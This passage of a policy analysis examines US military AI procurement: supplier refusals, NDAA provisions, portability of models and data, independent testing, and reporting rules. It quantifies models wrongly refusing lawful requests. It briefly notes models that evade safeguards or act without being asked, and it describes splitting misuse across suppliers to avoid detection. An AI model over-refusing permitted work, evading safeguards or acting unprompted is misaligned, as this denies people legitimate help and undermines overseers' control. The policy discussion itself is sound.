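Companies and their models also refuse lawful requests, through caution or error. Suppose a request must pass through four layers, each of which independently refuses 5 percent of lawful requests by mistake. About 19 percent of lawful requests would be blocked. If the four were substitutes, so that any one of them could fulfill the request, all four would refuse only about six lawful requests in a million. A commander with an hour to search intercepted messages for signs of an attack would have good reason to prefer substitutes. A supplier whose refusal could stop a president from breaking the law could also stop a lawful rescue. The Washington Times article opposes this kind of private veto.

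The calculation also depends on each company understanding what the official is asking for. On a classified network, a supplier may see very little of how the military uses its product. Even if it can see the requests, Davidson and colleagues note that some misuse looks legal in a single session and becomes apparent only across many. An official with several suppliers could make such misuse harder to spot by giving each one a piece of the task. One model could match phones to names, another map the owners' movements, and a third summarize their messages, without any developer seeing the whole plan.

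Replacing a supplier takes time, and delay hurts some plans more than others. A surveillance program that runs for years can survive a seven-month change of model. A coup might have only hours to succeed, so even a short interruption could defeat it unless the plotters already have a second model working.

The probability of 0.5 also assumes that a company is equally likely to refuse any unlawful request. A company would presumably be much more likely to refuse an open request to help overthrow Congress than a request to analyze data that it believes the government bought legally. Officials, soldiers and judges can refuse too, so the companies aren't the only check on a plan that still needs many of these people.

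## Which procurement rules would keep the companies independent?

Congress can change the rules for how the military buys AI, usually through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy each year. The House passed its bill for fiscal year 2027, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026. A Senate committee approved another, S. 4784, but the full Senate hadn't taken it up by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise on November 28, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026). If Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would start over.

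The provisions in these two bills are therefore still proposals, and some would strengthen the state's control over companies. Senate provisions would restrict stock buybacks and dividends by defense contractors, which are normally a company's own decisions. Lockheed Martin would have little choice but to comply, while Google might give up its defense contracts instead if the rule applied to it. The House bill, by contrast, would limit which of the department's standard clauses apply to commercial products (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). That might help a supplier resist an "any lawful use" clause, depending on which clauses the limit covers.

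### Exclusion only for hostile acts

The D.C. Circuit held that FASCSA, the law that still keeps Anthropic out of defense work, doesn't require hostile intent. Congress could add that requirement, in line with Castro's view that exclusion powers aren't for contract disputes. Fear would then do less to bind companies to the government, since a company that refused its terms would lose only the sale.

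None of the section headings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the committee reported it in June, mentions a test of hostile intent. Section 1801 has the same heading as § 3252, the older of the two exclusion laws, so it probably amends that law, but the heading doesn't show whether it would narrow or widen the power to exclude. Section 1804 would change the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that can recommend exclusions. A summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats, apparently of this section, describes enhancing the council's authorities to identify threats from foreign adversaries. That purpose is closer to what reformers want, but the change wouldn't by itself stop an agency from excluding an American company for other reasons.

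A second reform would guarantee companies a hearing. FASCSA's ordinary procedure gives a company notice and 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it, but officials can skip this step when they find an urgent threat to national security. They have good reason to want that exception, because advance notice would give a real saboteur time to act. Congress could let the department disconnect a suspect product at once but require a hearing within, say, two weeks, conducted by an official who had no part in the contract talks. Such a hearing would have let Anthropic correct the claim that it could shut Claude down during an operation.

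Narrower powers might also push officials toward less visible methods. A company that is formally designated receives a letter it can challenge in court, but it has very little to challenge if a contracting officer stops choosing it.

### Publishing the agreements

Spending on other transaction agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to Government Accountability Office figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. Most of the money went to large traditional defense contractors rather than newcomers. According to Field, Section 817 of the Senate bill would make the department report these agreements publicly in the same way as other contracts.

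Reporting would help outsiders measure how much a company depends on the military, but it wouldn't reveal much about the terms. Public contract records list the recipient, dates and value but don't reproduce the agreement. Anyone could look up how much money the department had committed to Google and still not know whether Google had kept any limits on surveillance. To make those limits public, Congress would have to require publication of the clauses on permitted use, with operational details removed. OpenAI has already published some of its own clauses, so this is possible for at least part of a classified agreement.

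The department can reply that an enemy who learns what a military model won't do can plan around it. It also values other transactions because officials can negotiate them quickly. In line with that view, Section 823 of the House bill would preserve officials' power to negotiate and have them judge prototype projects by performance, speed and how well they fit the military's needs. Companies don't want rivals to see their prices, but Congress could leave prices out of the published text.

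Publishing the terms could make them more alike. A company that saw a rival's better terms could ask for the same ones, which OpenAI wanted the department to allow. But a company could also see that every rival had conceded and decide that it should too.

Members of Congress can ask contractors for this information directly, but late in 2026 President Trump directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their work and to coordinate with it on them, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. A company that wants its next contract may hesitate to answer a senator candidly when the White House is involved in the reply. Legally requiring the department to publish the information would avoid putting the company in that position. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House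 Armed Services Committee, said after the election that its oversight would include contracts with private companies.

### Limits that Congress writes

A supplier's contractual ban on mass surveillance binds the government only while it uses that supplier. A statute would apply whichever model the military used, so officials couldn't avoid it by replacing Anthropic with OpenAI. Legislation would therefore do the most of all these reforms to stop the government from switching to a more willing supplier. It would also narrow what an "any lawful use" term permits without renegotiation, since a use that Congress had banned would no longer be lawful.

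In 2024 the House passed a surveillance bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. A similar law could prevent much of the phone-location search in the Tulsa example if it covered the Army command that bought the records. The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data. The bill expired when that Congress ended without a Senate vote.

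Executive rules are a weaker substitute. President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI requires agencies to manage the risks of "high impact" uses, but Toh and Ayoub point out that an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a year and renew the waiver indefinitely. The memorandum also lets each agency decide how limits on foreign intelligence surveillance apply to training or using a model. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still considering how to revise the memorandum.

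The department's own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. In 2019 the department disclosed that no weapon had ever needed this review. Toh and Ayoub want the directive to specify a minimum level of human oversight between identifying a target and firing. Since 2025 the department has had to report waivers of the directive to Congress, but this requirement doesn't restrict the waivers. The House bill has a section on updating the policy and another on a pilot program for technology that verifies "human authorization for consequential actions".

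Emil Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that such policies would change more often than before. His examples, in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, were autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. A law requiring a person to approve every shot could make that interceptor useless. Congress could instead require human approval when AI selects people as targets, and leave missile defense to the department's policy. But Michael is right that technology changes faster than statutes. The department asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, so a definition written in 2026 might soon be out of date.

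Legislation could also weaken a company's case for refusing a use. If Congress debated the use and expressly allowed it, the company would find it harder to argue that it was waiting for democratic rules.

### Approvals that travel

A developer depends on its host partly because the host already has security approval. Section 1622 of the Senate bill would require the department to issue standard procedures and paperwork for the risk management process that leads to an authorization to operate. Standard forms would make it easier for a developer to move to a second host or a different military service. A stronger rule would require each official to accept a colleague's security evidence unless the new use involved different data or a different network.

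The department has fewer objections here, because faster approvals would help it too. The House bill even has a section on an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". Security officials might still insist on their own review, with some justification, because a model that is safe with maintenance records may not be safe with raw intercepts.

But separate approvals by each agency also protect suppliers, as the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos during the ban suggests. If every agency relied on a single approval, withdrawing it could remove a model from all of them on the same day. Congress could reduce that risk by letting agencies share evidence without making one agency's rejection binding on the others.

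Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act directs the department to create a common security framework for the AI it buys and to write it into its contracting rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). The framework covers source code, development methods, and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The law firm expects it to influence security standards well beyond defense. If a company's military and public models share the same weights, the department's rules could affect how the company guards its main product. This influence may be welcome, since stolen weights would be a serious problem for everyone, but it gives the department more say over a developer's internal operations than an ordinary purchase does.

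### Data and software that can move

Civilian purchasing guidance already favors portability. The White House budget office's April 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to seek terms that let them move data and models between suppliers, and to bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. But the memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems, so it leaves out the classified work where lock-in has mattered most. The Defense Department's 2025 guidebook on intellectual property advises its buyers to plan early for the rights they'll need and to negotiate special licenses where standard ones don't meet their needs.

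The two defense bills would change the starting point for those negotiations by giving the military "government purpose rights" by default. These rights let the government use software for its own purposes and have other contractors work on it for the government, but they don't let it hand the software over for commercial use. The Senate bill would apply this default only to noncommercial products. The House bill is much broader and, as Field summarizes it, would cover all software under a contract, subcontract "or other agreement" unless someone proves otherwise.

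A developer that paid to train its own model could probably prove that it had. Proving this for a military version would be harder, because the developer might have adapted it partly with government money. It's also unclear whether model weights count as software under these rules. If the default applied, the department could ask another contractor to alter a model so that it refuses fewer requests, and the original developer might be unable to object.

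Portability therefore has different effects depending on what the government can take away.

| What the government can move | What it gains | Which supplier could still block a use |
|---|---|---|
| Its data, instructions and records of use | A faster start with a different model | Any developer or host it currently uses, until it finds another |
| The same model, to a different host | Protection if one host fails or withdraws | The developer, through its license or safeguards |
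| The model, with a right to run and change it | Continued use after the developer objects | Perhaps a host, but not the developer |

All three reduce lock-in but weaken some supplier's power to refuse, and the first weakens it least. Under the first, the department could keep the instructions that analysts wrote for Claude and test them on ChatGPT, without gaining any right to use Claude against Anthropic's wishes. The third would suit a commander who can't risk losing a tool during a war, but it would nearly end the developer's say over that version. Combining the first with limits set by Congress would let the military leave a bad supplier without making suppliers' refusals the only protection against abuse.

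Section 1637 of the Senate bill would also separate military work from public products. It would update the department's contracting rules so that companies can't use government data to train commercial models. Military feedback would then have less influence on the models everyone else uses. The rule would have drawbacks, including for the military, since a company that can't use military data to improve its main model may put less effort into the military version.

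### Tests by someone other than the buyer or seller

Independent testing would make the department less reliant on suppliers' claims. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit asked its vendors to fill in worksheets on responsible AI. A review the next year found that companies often left out basic details about how their algorithms worked. According to Toh and Ayoub, the unit also lacked the staff and tools to check and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The office that oversees testing of major weapons is responsible for 268 systems, and Hegseth has since halved its staff and ended its contractor support.

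Portability makes testing more important, because a military that combines one company's model with another's platform will meet faults that neither company finds alone. In a Navy exercise off California, drone boats from BlackSea Technologies ran on Anduril's software, and the Navy had such trouble coordinating them that it paused for safety. Anduril said it later fixed the problem.

The main objection to a two-month test is that it would miss Hegseth's 30-day goal and leave the military using older models than the public uses. Officials could let office staff use a model during testing and wait for the results before connecting it to target selection.

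Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, had proposed a bill by early October that would rely on reporting instead. It would cover AI contractors with defense deals worth $100 million or more, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would have to tell the department who has access to their model weights, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would also have to report serious incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours and significant flaws within seven days, and confirm their information at least every 90 days. The bill's reach would depend heavily on whether the threshold counts contract ceilings or actual spending. Judging by the recorded commitments, spending under OpenAI's 2025 agreement falls far short of $100 million, so the agreement would qualify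 only if ceilings count.

With these reports, the department would know much more about its suppliers. It would also turn from a customer into something like a safety regulator, since it would learn about problems in a company's research as well as in the product it bought. An outside testing body would avoid some of that, provided neither the department nor the companies controlled it. Otherwise, whoever wrote the tests could use them to steer what developers build.

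### Advisers with two employers

Conflict-of-interest rules would weaken the personal ties between the companies and their customer. The watchdog group POGO asked Congress in February to expose and limit such conflicts. One section of the House bill would ban certain former officers and officials from lobbying the department, and another would limit outside income for people in the defense secretary's office. Judging by their headings, neither section covers an Army Reserve officer who keeps an executive job at Palantir, or an OpenAI engineer who works inside a military command.

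A rule could require advisers who work for technology companies to publish their financial interests and stay out of discussions of products like their employer's. That might bar Detachment 201, the Army's unit of technology executives, from most of the subjects the Army wants its advice on. The Army could fairly object that few people understand the newest models, and that if it excluded them it would have to rely on salespeople for advice.

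Independent testing would need the same scarce experts as military advising. If Congress barred people with recent industry experience from both jobs, the testers might be independent but have never worked on a frontier model. A shorter ban and government salaries high enough to attract people from industry would reduce that problem, but the Defense Department would need several years to build such a staff.
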